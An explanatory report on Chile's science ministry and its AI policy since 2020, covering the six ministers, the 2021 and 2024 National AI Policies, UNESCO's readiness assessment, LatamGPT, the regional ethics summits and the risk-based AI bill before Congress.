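# Chile's Ministry of Science and its AI policy leaders since 2020

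## Who has run Chile's science ministry since 2020, and what did its 2021 AI policy set out?

Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation, or MinCiencia, funds public research and writes the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It published Chile's first National AI Policy in 2021 and an updated version in 2024. In May 2024 the government sent Congress an AI bill that the ministry had drafted. Six people have led the ministry since 2020, under presidents Sebastián Piñera (centre-right), Gabriel Boric (left) and José Antonio Kast (right). Kast's government now wants to replace the 2024 bill with its own text.

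### The ministry and its powers

Congress created the ministry by Law 21.105, which Piñera promulgated in July 2018. Until then, CONICYT, a commission under the Ministry of Education, ran the state's research funding. The new ministry began work on 1 October 2019 with 45 staff, and its 2020 budget was about 430,700 million pesos. It funds research through its agency ANID (Agencia Nacional de Investigación y Desarrollo), which awards grants and scholarships. In *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, its handover report from Boric's government to the next, the ministry describes itself as the main state body responsible for financing science and technology.

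Under the law, the ministry also advises the President on policies, plans and programmes, and may propose regulation. It cannot inspect AI systems or fine the companies that sell them. No single authority oversees AI in Chile, according to *AI laws and regulation in Chile*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. The National Cybersecurity Agency supervises the security of essential services, and a new Personal Data Protection Agency will enforce the rules on personal data once it is fully operational. A presidential decree approved the National AI Policy, but the policy is a strategy and does not bind companies.

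### Six ministers

| Minister | In office | President | Background | Main act on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrés Couve | December 2018 to 11 March 2022 | Piñera | Neurobiologist | First National AI Policy and Action Plan, 2021 |
| Flavio Salazar | 11 March to 6 September 2022 | Boric | Immunologist, former vice-rector of the University of Chile | No AI policy or government bill in this term |
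| Silvia Díaz | 6 September 2022 to 10 March 2023 | Boric | Chemist, former scientific director of the foundation behind the Congreso Futuro science festival | No AI policy or government bill in this term |
| Aisén Etcheverry | 10 March 2023 to July 2025 | Boric | Lawyer, former director of ANID | Updated policy and AI bill, both 2024 |
| Aldo Valle | July 2025 to 11 March 2026 | Boric | Lawyer, former rector of the University of Valparaíso | Passage of the AI bill through the Chamber of Deputies, October 2025 |
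| Ximena Lincolao | Since 11 March 2026 | Kast | Educator and software entrepreneur | Plan to replace the AI bill |

Etcheverry started on 10 March 2023, when the press reported the appointment as part of a cabinet reshuffle. Some reference pages incorrectly give 16 August 2023.

Salazar and Díaz both left office before the update of the AI policy began in 2023. Salazar inherited Couve's policy and its Action Plan, and produced no new AI strategy in his six months as minister. The ministry dates the diagnosis behind the update to 2022 and 2023, a span that includes Díaz's term. The update began under Etcheverry, who had sat on the expert committee for the 2021 policy while running ANID. As minister, she reconvened the 2021 experts to discuss ChatGPT and similar systems, and Mediabanco, a Chilean news service, quoted her view that knowledge was the way to deal with fear of the technology.

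### How a government bill becomes law

A government bill starts when the President sends it to one of the two chambers of Congress, the Chamber of Deputies or the Senate. A committee of that chamber hears ministers and outside experts and votes on whether there should be a law on the matter at all. The full chamber then votes on the same question. This general approval leaves the individual articles open. Legislators and the President may next submit amendments, and the committee and then the full chamber go through the text article by article. The other chamber repeats the procedure. If it changes the text, the bill returns to the first chamber, and if the first chamber rejects the changes, a joint committee looks for a compromise. The President then signs the law or returns it with objections. Most amendments alter a phrase or an article, but a substitute amendment (*indicación sustitutiva*)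 replaces the whole text, while the bill keeps its number and its place in the procedure. The Constitution requires every amendment to relate directly to the bill's central ideas. CMS records that the government introduced the AI bill on 7 May 2024 and that the Chamber of Deputies approved it on 13 October 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

### How Couve's ministry prepared the 2021 policy

Work on the policy began before the ministry had formally opened. *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Diario Oficial, 2021), the decree that approved the policy, includes a history of its drafting. In the first half of 2019, Couve's team and two other ministries compared AI strategies published by other governments, mostly in the northern hemisphere, and found more than 30 AI projects planned or running in Chile's public services. Piñera then commissioned a policy and an action plan.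 The Senate's committee on future challenges had meanwhile done its own study, and in September 2019 it presented Piñera and Couve with its assessment that a national strategy was urgent.

That month Couve convened a committee of 12 experts from fields such as computer science, law, economics and sociology. Two academics who had led the Senate's study joined it. A parallel group of officials from other ministries reviewed drafts and listed existing AI projects. The government had meant to launch the policy in April 2020. Social unrest in Chile and then COVID-19 forced it to postpone the launch, according to the OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies. The ministry used the extra time for public participation.

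The ministry first published a tentative table of contents for the policy and invited anyone to contribute, and more than 1,300 people replied. About 400 people then met in working groups across all the regions, and 15 online seminars drew more than 5,300. Interested groups also organised 70 discussions of their own. The ministry put total participation at over 8,000. Around two thirds of those participants had attended a seminar, which requires much less involvement than commenting on a draft.

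Only 209 people and organisations commented on the draft itself, in an online consultation from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021) shows that 71 per cent of respondents were men, half lived in the Santiago metropolitan region and almost 60 per cent held a master's degree or a doctorate, so they were not representative of the country. There were no replies from the regions of Antofagasta, O'Higgins and Maule. Most respondents approved of most proposals, so the comments mattered more than the votes. Some respondents objected that the draft put infrastructure ahead of people, and the ministry moved talent development to the front. It also added an objective on training for all workers and merged three of the draft's six principles, on safety, inclusion and society, into one.

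### What the policy contained

Couve presented the policy at the Cerro Calán observatory in Santiago in late October 2021; Carey's *Chile presenta su primera Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), a law firm's bulletin, gives the date as the 27th. The policy covers the ten years to 2031. It aimed to bring Chile above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile, on a range of AI indicators, and to make it the leading country for AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. Four principles apply throughout: AI should serve people's well-being, rights and security; it should support sustainable development; it should be inclusive; and Chile should take part in international work on AI while keeping to its own needs.

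The measures fall under three headings, which the policy calls axes.

The axis on enabling factors covers talent, infrastructure and data. Chile was short of about 65,000 digital professionals a year, and only one in a thousand workers was in research, an eighth of the OECD average. The ministry proposed AI teaching from school to doctorate, faster construction of fibre and 5G networks, and a data protection law that drew on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Chile was still far from its ambition of becoming a technology hub for the southern hemisphere, as only 57 per cent of households had a fixed internet connection at the time, according to the telecommunications regulator's figures in the policy.

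The next axis, development and adoption, concerns the use of AI by universities, companies and the state. The starting point was again low, with 2.2 per cent of companies in a government survey using data analysis. The ministry planned joint research between universities and industry, support for start-ups, training for executives and senior officials, and changes to public procurement so that state bodies could buy AI systems properly and, where possible, from Chilean developers.

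The remaining axis covers ethics, regulation and the effects of AI on society, including algorithmic transparency, jobs, consumers, intellectual property, cybersecurity and gender. The ministry cited widely differing forecasts for jobs. Some estimates put the average probability of automation in Chile at between 42 and 52 per cent, among the highest in the OECD, while the consultancy PwC expected automation to affect 1 per cent of jobs at the start of the 2020s and 28 per cent by the end of the 2030s. Faced with this range, the ministry proposed modest measures: better labour-market data, retraining and a review of employment law.

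### Regulation in the 2021 policy

The 2021 policy took a different approach to law from the later bill. The ministry argued that uncertainty about the rules hindered research and investment, and it promised to review existing legislation and decide what to repeal or update. It did not propose a general AI law because it considered statutes too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. Instead, it wanted an agile public institution that would advise each sector's regulators, publish guides to good practice and explore regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. The goal stated in the Diario Oficial was a flexible legal framework and an ecosystem that was "no sobre regulado" (not over-regulated).

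The policy already had some elements of risk-based regulation, in which rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. The ministry promised transparency standards for "critical applications" and wanted checks for gender discrimination to match the importance of each system. CMS lists a risk-based perspective among the policy's features. But the policy contained no risk categories, banned uses or fines, which came with the AI bill two and a half years later. The ministry did want legislation on personal data and cybersecurity, and Congress has since passed new laws on both.

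### The Action Plan, its money and CENIA

The policy sets goals, and a separate Action Plan lists the measures for reaching them. The newspaper Semanario Local reported that at the launch the ministry counted 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives, with public investment of 26 billion pesos. That was a little over 30 million US dollars at the time, or about 6 per cent of the ministry's 2020 budget. The initiatives ranged from foreign doctoral scholarships for AI to the 5G network, which the telecommunications authorities were already building.

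The state had agreed to carry out only some of the initiatives in its AI action plan. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* labels each initiative as a recommendation, confirmed, in progress or completed. A recommendation is an idea from someone who took part in drafting the policy, and the body that would have to carry it out has not confirmed it. Of the 35 initiatives on talent, 23 were recommendations, 10 were in progress and 2 were complete. The recommendations included school curriculum reform, on which much of the policy's talent strategy depended. Several of the initiatives in progress had little connection to the policy. The Ministry of Education had started its programme for teaching computational thinking in 2019, and one course taught small businesses about online commerce.

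ANID selected the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) in its 2021 competition for centres of excellence, which gives winners several years of core funding. CENIA is a publicly funded research centre with no regulatory powers. Its director, the computer scientist Álvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, had served on the policy's expert committee. The centre later became the ministry's main technical partner on AI and helped with the work that led to the policy's 2024 update.

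### The next government's verdict

Boric's government took office on 11 March 2022, less than five months after the launch. In its handover report, the Ministerio de Ciencia made three criticisms of what it had found.

The policy's principles had not become working guidelines. Officials who wanted to buy or build an AI system had no common standard for judging its risks, arranging human supervision or deciding what to require of suppliers. The ministry considered this gap more serious after generative AI spread and people began using it for sexualised images of children, disinformation and impersonation.

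Also, nobody had systematically measured how well public bodies managed their data, what computing infrastructure they had or how many of their staff understood AI, so ministers had to set priorities with incomplete information.

Coordination was the remaining weakness. The network of officials responsible for AI in the ministries was small and had no formal status, so work could stop when staff changed. Monitoring of the Action Plan had barely begun.

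This judgement deserves some caution because it comes from a successor, in a document that goes on to present the successor's own remedies. Couve had only a few months to carry out a ten-year plan, and generative AI became a mass product after he had left. Boric's ministry took until 2024 to issue guidelines for public bodies. Still, much of the diagnosis agrees with what Couve's own ministry wrote in the 2021 policy. The ministry acknowledged that Chile had no indicators or baselines for the use of AI and that public services did not coordinate their AI projects, and it promised new indicators and a census of AI in the state. The main disagreement is over how much a strategy should have settled before its launch.

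According to Semanario Local, Couve said at the launch that the policy would build the capacity to develop and use AI responsibly and help citizens understand its advantages and risks. He also presented it as proof that the ministry could steer the country's development as well as fund research. His successors gave him some credit. The handover report calls the policy a relevant foundation and says it made Chile a regional reference point. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (May 2024) attributed Chile's leading place in the Latin American AI Index to the 2021 version.

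The rankings are weak evidence for that claim. Chile already ranked second in Latin America, behind Uruguay, in the 2020 edition of an international index of government AI readiness, a year before the policy appeared. Boric's ministry also warned that such indices could not show how prepared state institutions were to use AI ethically, safely and effectively.

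## How did work with UNESCO shape the 2024 policy update and Chile's regional role?

In 2023, Etcheverry's ministry turned to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, for evidence that rankings could not provide. UNESCO had developed a method for assessing how well a country is prepared for AI, and the findings for Chile went into the updated National AI Policy of May 2024. At a regional summit it hosted with UNESCO in October 2023, Chile also became chair of a new working group on AI ethics.

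### What UNESCO's method measures

In November 2021, a month after Couve launched Chile's first AI policy, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It is a shared standard rather than a treaty, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. It bases principles such as accountability, transparency and privacy on human rights, human dignity and environmental sustainability, and lists measures for governments. UNESCO considers light-touch regulation insufficient, while Couve's main worry had been over-regulation.

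The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is UNESCO's tool for checking how prepared a country is to follow the Recommendation. UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) describes its three stages. Researchers begin with a long questionnaire that combines statistics with questions about whether particular laws and policies exist and have been evaluated. They then consult officials, companies, academics and civil society. Finally, they recommend ways to close the gaps they found, with a responsible institution and a timeframe for each. The RAM does not produce an overall score.

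The consultancy Foresight collected the information in Chile and drafted the report. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity, paid for the work. The ministry coordinated the regional workshops, and other ministries supplied much of the data. Foresight Consulting (2024) describes the work as a collaboration with the ministry that was also meant to produce ideas for the policy update. The assessment therefore applied an outside standard but was not an independent audit.

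Chile was the first country in Latin America to complete UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM). UNESCO's foreword to the resulting report calls Chile the first in the world, but the report's summary says "one of the first". *RAM Methodology*, an explainer from the Latin American AI Index (ILIA), counts 14 countries in the region that have taken up the method.

### What the assessment found

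| Dimension | What the questionnaire covers | Findings for Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | AI law, data protection, procurement, access to information, liability | Outdated data protection law; no law on buying AI systems; no duty to tell people that they are dealing with one |
| Social and cultural | Inclusion, public trust, environment, health, culture | Almost no gender gap in internet use, but a wide one in science and technology degrees; no policy on AI and indigenous languages |
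| Scientific and educational | Research spending, publications, patents, teaching | Research spending of 0.34 per cent of GDP in 2020, low for the OECD; only six first-time AI patent filings |
| Economic | Jobs, business spending, investment | No figures on how many job advertisements ask for AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | Connectivity, data centres, computing power, standards | Good internet access overall; too little computing power and few data centres |

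The legal findings had the most direct consequences. Chile's data protection law dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of about sixty proposed amendments. A public body needed no special approval to buy an AI system, and no law gave people a specific remedy if such a system harmed them. In 2022, though, the government's digital division published a guide to ethics in data science projects, and the procurement agency ChileCompra issued model tender terms for algorithms and AI.

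The experts UNESCO consulted also pointed to political obstacles. Ministries struggled to agree on priorities, public services lacked technical knowledge, and four-year presidential terms made long-term policy difficult. UNESCO nevertheless praised the continuity of the AI policy between Piñera's government and Boric's. The ministry later judged what it had inherited less favourably, and UNESCO itself noted elsewhere in the report that Chile had no way of tracking whether its AI programmes worked.

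The consultation took place in June and July 2023. Just over 200 people attended six in-person workshops, each in a different region and on a different subject, and more than 100 experts took part online. Participants imagined good and bad versions of Chile in 2050 and worked backwards to what the country would have to do now, a technique called backcasting.

The topics discussed depended partly on local concerns. In the mining region of Antofagasta, participants hoped that AI would take over dangerous jobs but feared that it would displace workers faster than they could retrain. The group in Araucanía wanted a chance to test new rules before Congress made them law. In Magallanes, in the far south, people worried about electronic waste and the energy that large models consume. Participants in several workshops were concerned that a few foreign companies controlled the technology and had not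 designed it for Chile.

UNESCO made 20 recommendations: five on regulation, six on institutions and nine on skills and capacity. It wanted Congress to pass the pending bills on personal data and cybersecurity quickly. It also proposed a specialised AI body, discussions on an AI law that accounts for levels of risk, guidelines for public services by mid-2024, AI strategies for municipalities, and open datasets in Chilean Spanish and indigenous languages. UNESCO put ten of the 20 on a priority list, though its closing table rates one of them, on procurement, as medium priority. It gave low priority to mechanisms for monitoring the policy's implementation.

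### From the assessment to the 2024 update

One of UNESCO's recommendations was to update the National AI Policy, which the ministry was already doing. A ministerial committee set up to incorporate UNESCO's principles first met on 4 August 2023, before the report came out. The assessment therefore influenced the content of the update more than the decision to make one. The ministry then planned to change only the axis on ethics and regulation and to publish by the end of 2023, but the final version came later and covered more.

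Etcheverry launched the updated policy on 2 May 2024 at La Moneda, the presidential palace, with UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, and presented the AI bill at the same event. According to UNESCO, Etcheverry said the RAM results had been key to identifying gaps in governance. Digital Watch's *Chile introduces updated national AI policy and new AI legislation* traces both the policy and the bill to UNESCO's recommendations. This is too simple for the bill, since a group of deputies had introduced their own in April 2023, before the workshops began.

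The 2024 update changed governance most. In its handover report, the Ministerio de Ciencia says one of the main gaps was the state's ability to regulate, coordinate and supervise AI, and to use it ethically itself. The updated policy provided for coordination between ministers and regular monitoring of the Action Plan, both close to what UNESCO had proposed. The ministry also gave more weight to gender, inclusion and the regions outside Santiago. The assessment had also supplied evidence for this change, showing that 69.5 per cent of urban households but only 10.1 per cent of rural ones had high-speed fixed internet in 2022. Computing infrastructure and the management of public data received more attention for similar reasons.

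Generative AI, the other main addition, is less closely tied to the work with UNESCO. Workshop participants raised its use for disinformation, but the ministry would have had to deal with the technology anyway because its misuse was already a public issue in Chile.

### What the ministry carried out by March 2026

Most of the evidence on implementation comes from the ministry's own handover report, which it wrote partly to persuade the next government to continue its work.

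Circular 711, issued in 2024 with a guide, sets out how public services should develop and use AI. It covers transparency, the ability to explain a system's decisions, personal data and non-discrimination. The ministry presents it as the state's first official and uniform guidance on AI. That claim is fair if it refers to general guidance for the whole public sector, because the 2022 guide and tender terms that UNESCO listed were narrower. The ministry does not report how many services follow the circular.

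Coordination improved on paper and, to some extent, in practice. Between 2023 and 2025 the ministry expanded its network of contact officials to 18 ministries and services, which report periodically on their parts of the Action Plan. A council of ministers for AI first met in 2025, a year after the launch. But the ministry advised its successors to give the network formal status and rely less on informal arrangements. Four years after criticising Couve's government for the same weakness, the ministry had not fully solved it.

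In 2024 and 2025, a programme called Municipios a la VanguardIA trained municipalities in the responsible use of AI. This fell short of the local AI strategies UNESCO had recommended, although UNESCO had set a 2026 deadline for them.

A public register of algorithms offers firmer evidence because a university runs it. GobLab, the public innovation laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University, documents automated systems in Chilean public bodies, and its count rose from 50 in 2021 to 117 in the latest figures. These systems help officials with tasks such as allocating benefits, managing hospital waiting lists and preventing crime. GobLab also offers tools for detecting bias and assessing a system's likely effects, and the social security institute IPS has used the project's tools on its own systems. The ministry sponsored the project and sat on its steering committee, but did not build it. The state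 still does not routinely use the register and tools when it buys and audits AI, and the ministry recommended that it do so.

The handover report does not include a completion rate for the Action Plan as a whole. According to a Radio Nuevo Mundo headline at the launch, the updated plan had more than 100 committed actions for 2026. The ministry describes selected achievements and mentions a website for tracking the plan, but does not state how many actions were completed. UNESCO had suggested a compliance report for 2025, which would have supplied that figure.

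Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (October 2026) reports that Chile ranked first in the region's AI index with 71.4 points, ahead of Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67. This ranking is not independent evidence of Chile's regional role, because CENIA, the ministry's technical partner, developed the index. CENIA presented the 2024 edition with ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) Reconfirms Chile, Brazil and Uruguay* (2024).

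### LatamGPT

The ministry's most ambitious AI project was LatamGPT, a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. CENIA proposed it in 2023, when the leading models were trained mainly on English text and often handled the region's dialects, laws and institutions poorly. The ministry adopted the project because it matched the updated policy's aim of supporting models that use data in Spanish and indigenous languages.

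In April 2025 the ministry and CENIA signed an agreement with CAF, the region's development bank, which provided 250,000 US dollars. CENIA based the design on Llama 3.3, a model from the US company Meta, and planned versions with 50 to 70 billion parameters, the internal values adjusted during training. Its team collected 18 terabytes of text and filtered out duplicates, low-quality material and prohibited content. Spanish accounted for 46.9 per cent of the processing, English for 28.5 per cent and Portuguese for 22.1 per cent. Material on indigenous peoples remained scarce.

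The ministry's part was mostly diplomatic and administrative. It wrote to public bodies in Chile for permission to collect text from their websites, and most agreed. Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Peru, Costa Rica and Panama signed memoranda of understanding, and Mexico signed a letter of intent. More than 50 institutions in 15 countries were working with the project by the handover.

The ministry wanted LatamGPT to make the region less dependent on foreign technology. It has only partly done so thus far, because the model builds on Meta's work and its early training ran on Amazon's cloud. CENIA planned to move training gradually to a new computing centre with 96 advanced Nvidia chips at the University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile. The ministry scheduled the official launch for 10 February 2026, a month before Boric left office. The ministry's account describes the data and partnerships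 in detail but includes no test results comparing LatamGPT with other models, and the ministry left monitoring such tests to the next government.

### The Santiago Declaration

Chile hosted the first ministerial summit on AI ethics in Latin America and the Caribbean on 23 and 24 October 2023, with support from UNESCO and CAF. Accounts of its size differ. A press release carried by Mediabanco put 18 countries at the opening, while the ministry later wrote that 24 took part. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023) reports that 20 countries signed the final declaration.

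In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the governments committed to taking UNESCO's Recommendation and its assessment tools into account when writing AI policies. They wanted the region to do more than supply raw data and cheap annotation work to technology companies elsewhere. They also called for coordinated positions in international talks, shared computing resources and closer monitoring of AI's effects on workers. They were more cautious about regulation, agreeing only to start analysing whether they needed new laws.

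The declaration is a non-binding political statement with no penalties or budget, and each government decides how to act on it. Its most concrete result was a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. The governments elected Chile to head the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. In its foreword to the RAM report, UNESCO credits Chile with establishing a regional council, but the summit had approved only the working group meant to prepare one.

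### The later summits

Ministers and senior officials from 17 countries, including Chile, met in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024. Their declaration, published by Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC (2024), acknowledges the process that began in Santiago. The OECD's entry on the *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026) lists commitments to AI education, governance and cooperation between countries.

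The second summit in the Santiago series took place in Montevideo later in 2024. Governments there confirmed the working group as a permanent forum, approved a roadmap for 2024 and 2025, and decided to hold a ministerial summit every year. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reported that the 20 participating countries had unanimously chosen the Dominican Republic as the next host.

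The summits immediately fell behind their annual schedule. The organisers postponed the third from October 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, saying they wanted to secure participation at the highest political level, but it did not take place until 25 and 26 June 2026, in Santo Domingo. By then the first roadmap had run out. The new roadmap covers 2026 and 2027 and has five themes: regulation, work and skills, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. The OECD's entry on the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) lists the planned products, including a regional group of disinformation specialists, a manual for responding quickly to disinformation, an open course on gender and AI, and a data infrastructure standard.

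The working group's record so far consists mainly of declarations, two roadmaps and regular contact between governments. In Santo Domingo the countries credited the first roadmap with progress on regional instruments, but the OECD's summary names no finished ones. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that the number of documents mattered less than how many countries turned their commitments into policy (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, 2026). Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay who did not attend, welcomed the work on disinformation but regretted that the agreement did not mention sovereignty, the idea behind LatamGPT.

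Chile no longer leads the group. DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that the Dominican Republic took over the chair for 2026 and 2027 at the close of the summit. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) describes the Santiago declaration as part of the foundation for the new agenda. The OECD mentions Chile only as the 2023 host, and SciDev.Net's report does not mention it at all. Little public evidence shows what Kast's government has contributed since taking office in March 2026, though these short accounts do not rule out a Chilean role in the negotiations.

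Former minister Flavio Salazar Onfray (2026) argued in *La inteligencia artificial desde el Sur Global* that Latin America has experience to offer the rest of the world in areas such as public health and data protection, but that its voice will stay fragmented until its governments cooperate more closely.

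## What does the Boric government's AI bill of May 2024 require?

The AI bill divides uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans those in the top level, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, requires disclosure at the next level and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Etcheverry presented it with the updated AI policy on 2 May 2024, and it reached the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May. The Chamber passed it in October 2025, after cutting it from more than 30 permanent articles to 18. The shorter version keeps the four risk levels but drops some of the arrangements for enforcing them.

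### The deputies' bill and the merger

Eight deputies had introduced their own bill on 24 April 2023. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robotica* (2023) lists them, and their parties ranged from the Communists to the Christian Democrats and the populist Partido de la Gente. They too wanted to ban uses with unacceptable risk and set requirements for high-risk ones. But they also proposed a National AI Commission inside the ministry to evaluate and authorise AI systems, according to Diario Constitucional (2024).

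The Chamber's science committee spent eight months on this bill and heard from about 100 experts, by the count in *Proyecto de ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), slides that Etcheverry presented to the business association ICARE. A Senate working group consulted more than 100 specialists in the same period. The ministry drew on the work of both groups when it wrote the government's bill.

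In its handover report, the Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación describes the deputies' approach as restrictive. The ministry thought that such detailed rules would cost start-ups and small companies too much, and that the deputies had done nothing to encourage AI development. Chile also had no data protection agency at the time, so it was unclear who would enforce the rules. The government nevertheless chose to merge the two bills rather than compete with the deputies. The committee used the government's text as its base, and prior authorisation was dropped.

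### Why Etcheverry wanted a law

Couve's ministry had considered a general AI law too rigid. Etcheverry responded by varying the rules according to risk. In Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), she said that an algorithm designed to influence people's emotions was not the same as one that recommends music.

The ICARE slides, which Etcheverry presented to a business audience on 31 May 2024, contain little on the harms that made a law necessary. They give an average return of $2.80 for each dollar invested in AI and list four challenges: making Chile's rules compatible with those of other countries, developing the local industry, gaining international influence and attracting investment in infrastructure.

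The government gives fuller reasons for the bill in Boric's message to Congress, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024). It argues that AI systems are too fast, autonomous and opaque for traditional regulation. It mentions discrimination, manipulation, mass surveillance and harm to children, and adds that developers need to know which rules apply to them.

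### Who has to comply

The 2024 text covers providers, implementers, importers, distributors and providers' authorised representatives in Chile. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, whether free or for a fee. An implementer is any person, company or public body that uses an AI system, except for private use. Companies based abroad must comply if people use their systems' output in Chile, even if the software runs on foreign servers.

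The bill exempts systems used for national defence, and the Ministry of Defence would keep a confidential list of them. It also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions. Free and open-source components are exempt unless a provider sells or deploys them as part of a high-risk system.

### The four levels

| Level | Test in the 2024 text | Consequence | Maximum fine |
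|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Incompatible with fundamental rights; seven listed types | Ban | 20,000 UTM (about 1.46 billion pesos or US$1.4 million) |
| High risk | Significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers | Seven sets of duties | 10,000 UTM (about 728 million pesos or US$700,000) |
| Limited risk | Minor risk of manipulation, deception or error when people interact with the system | Tell people they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM (about 364 million pesos or US$350,000) |
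| No evident risk | Everything else | General principles only | None |

The peso amounts use the December 2026 value of the UTM, 72,802 pesos. The bill's risk levels closely follow those in the European Union's AI Act, but its maximum fine is much lower. The EU can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. Chile's maximum fine could hurt a local start-up but would mean little to a multinational, even though the supervisor would have to consider a company's sales.

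### What the bill bans

Two of the seven bans concern manipulation. One covers imperceptible techniques that lead people to harm their own health. The other covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, personality or poverty to change their behaviour in harmful ways. The government extended this ban to systems that damage people's honour or sexual integrity, especially children's. Two more bans cover sorting people by sensitive biometric data, and scoring them on their social behaviour or economic status, where this leads to harmful or discriminatory treatment.

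The remaining bans cover real-time biometric identification in public places, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and inferring people's emotions at work, in schools, at borders or in criminal justice.

The bill's bans on imperceptible techniques and biometric sorting don't apply to therapy if the patient gives specific consent. A much wider exception lets police and prosecutors use real-time biometric identification to prevent, investigate or punish crimes, including many less serious ones, so the ban on it would restrict shopping centres and stadiums far more than the police. The EU allows police to use real-time biometric identification only for a short list of purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack, and normally requires a court or independent authority to approve it first.

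### High-risk systems and who identifies them

A high-risk system is legal if it meets seven sets of requirements:

- a process for assessing and reducing risks throughout the system's life
- suitable training data and controls on how developers use it
- technical documentation showing that the system complies
- automatic records of its operation and of security events
- enough transparency for operators and the people concerned to understand it reasonably well
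- supervision by people with the right technical training
- adequate accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity

The standards may be lower for small companies. An operator whose system does not meet the standards must immediately switch it off, withdraw it or recall it. Implementers must also monitor high-risk systems in use. Anyone may report a serious incident to the supervisor, and the operator must then notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident.

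The bill leaves the list of high-risk systems to a regulation, which the ministry would issue on the proposal of a new AI advisory council. The council would revise its list at least every two years. Eight of its 15 members would represent public bodies, with three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. The EU put its main list of high-risk uses in an annex to the AI Act. Chile's approach makes it easier to add new uses, but companies would not know exactly which of their systems were high-risk until the regulation appeared, and a later minister could shorten the list without asking Congress.

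Companies would classify their own systems against the list. Radio Nuevo Mundo reported at the time that they would not need a certificate before going to market. The new data protection agency would supervise them, with powers to demand information, question staff, hear complaints and impose fines. The government chose this agency because AI systems depend on data.

Any public body could set up a test environment, where a provider tries out a system for a limited time under an agreed plan. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith would not face fines, but would still have to pay for any harm it caused. Small companies would have priority access, depending on the budget, and the government would promote training for them. The 2024 text would also change copyright law to let developers analyse large collections of protected works, as long as the analysis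 was not a disguised way of exploiting those works.

### An example: software for hiring

Suppose a Chilean retailer uses software from a US company to rank job applications and score video interviews. Under the 2024 text, the retailer is an implementer and the US company is a provider. Both must comply because the retailer uses the scores in Chile.

The bill could make it illegal to use software that infers from job applicants' faces or voices whether they are nervous or enthusiastic, because it bans inferring emotions in workplaces. It is debatable whether an interview that an applicant records at home takes place in a workplace. If a court decided that it did, the fine could reach 20,000 UTM.

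Without that feature, the software would probably be high-risk, because a biased ranking can deny people equal access to work. The EU's list includes recruitment software, but in Chile the classification would depend on the ministry's regulation. The companies would have to check the training data for bias, keep records, document how the ranking works and have a trained person supervise it. If the retailer then discovered that the software consistently ranked women lower, it would have to stop using the software or have it corrected, and tell the applicants affected. If the companies had ignored the high-risk requirements, the agency could fine them up to 10,000 UTM, depending on factors such as how many people they had harmed and whether they had cooperated. A rejected applicant could complain to the agency or sue for damages, but to win damages would have to prove fault.

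The bill applies most of its duties to "high-risk systems" rather than to the provider or the implementer, so in this example it is not obvious whether the US company or the retailer should have checked the training data. The retailer probably could not have done so without its supplier's help.

A chatbot that only answers applicants' questions would normally be limited-risk. The bill would require the companies only to "endeavour" (*procurar*) to tell applicants that it is a machine, unless this is obvious.

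### How the Chamber passed it

The science committee unanimously gave the merged bill general approval. The finance committee recommended rejecting the only article it had to consider, which dealt with the cost. The government's cost estimate included only one new expense, a head of department at the ministry, and some members thought this too low.

The full Chamber then gave general approval by 63 votes to 47, with 6 abstentions. The handover report's main text dates this vote to May 2025, but a footnote that includes the session number dates it to Monday 4 August 2025. The August date is more likely because the government submitted further amendments that month. If so, the vote took place under Valle, who had become minister in July.

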